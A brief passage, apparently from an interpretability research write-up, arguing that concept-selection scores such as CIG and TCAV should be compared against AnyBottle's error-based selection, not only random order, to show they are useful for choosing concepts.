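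Beating random order would still be weak evidence that CIG or TCAV is useful. A harder test would compare them with *AnyBottle*'s error-based selection, which needs no CAVs, on the same concept labels. If neither score matched that method at eight or twelve concepts, a builder would have little reason to use either one to choose the concepts.
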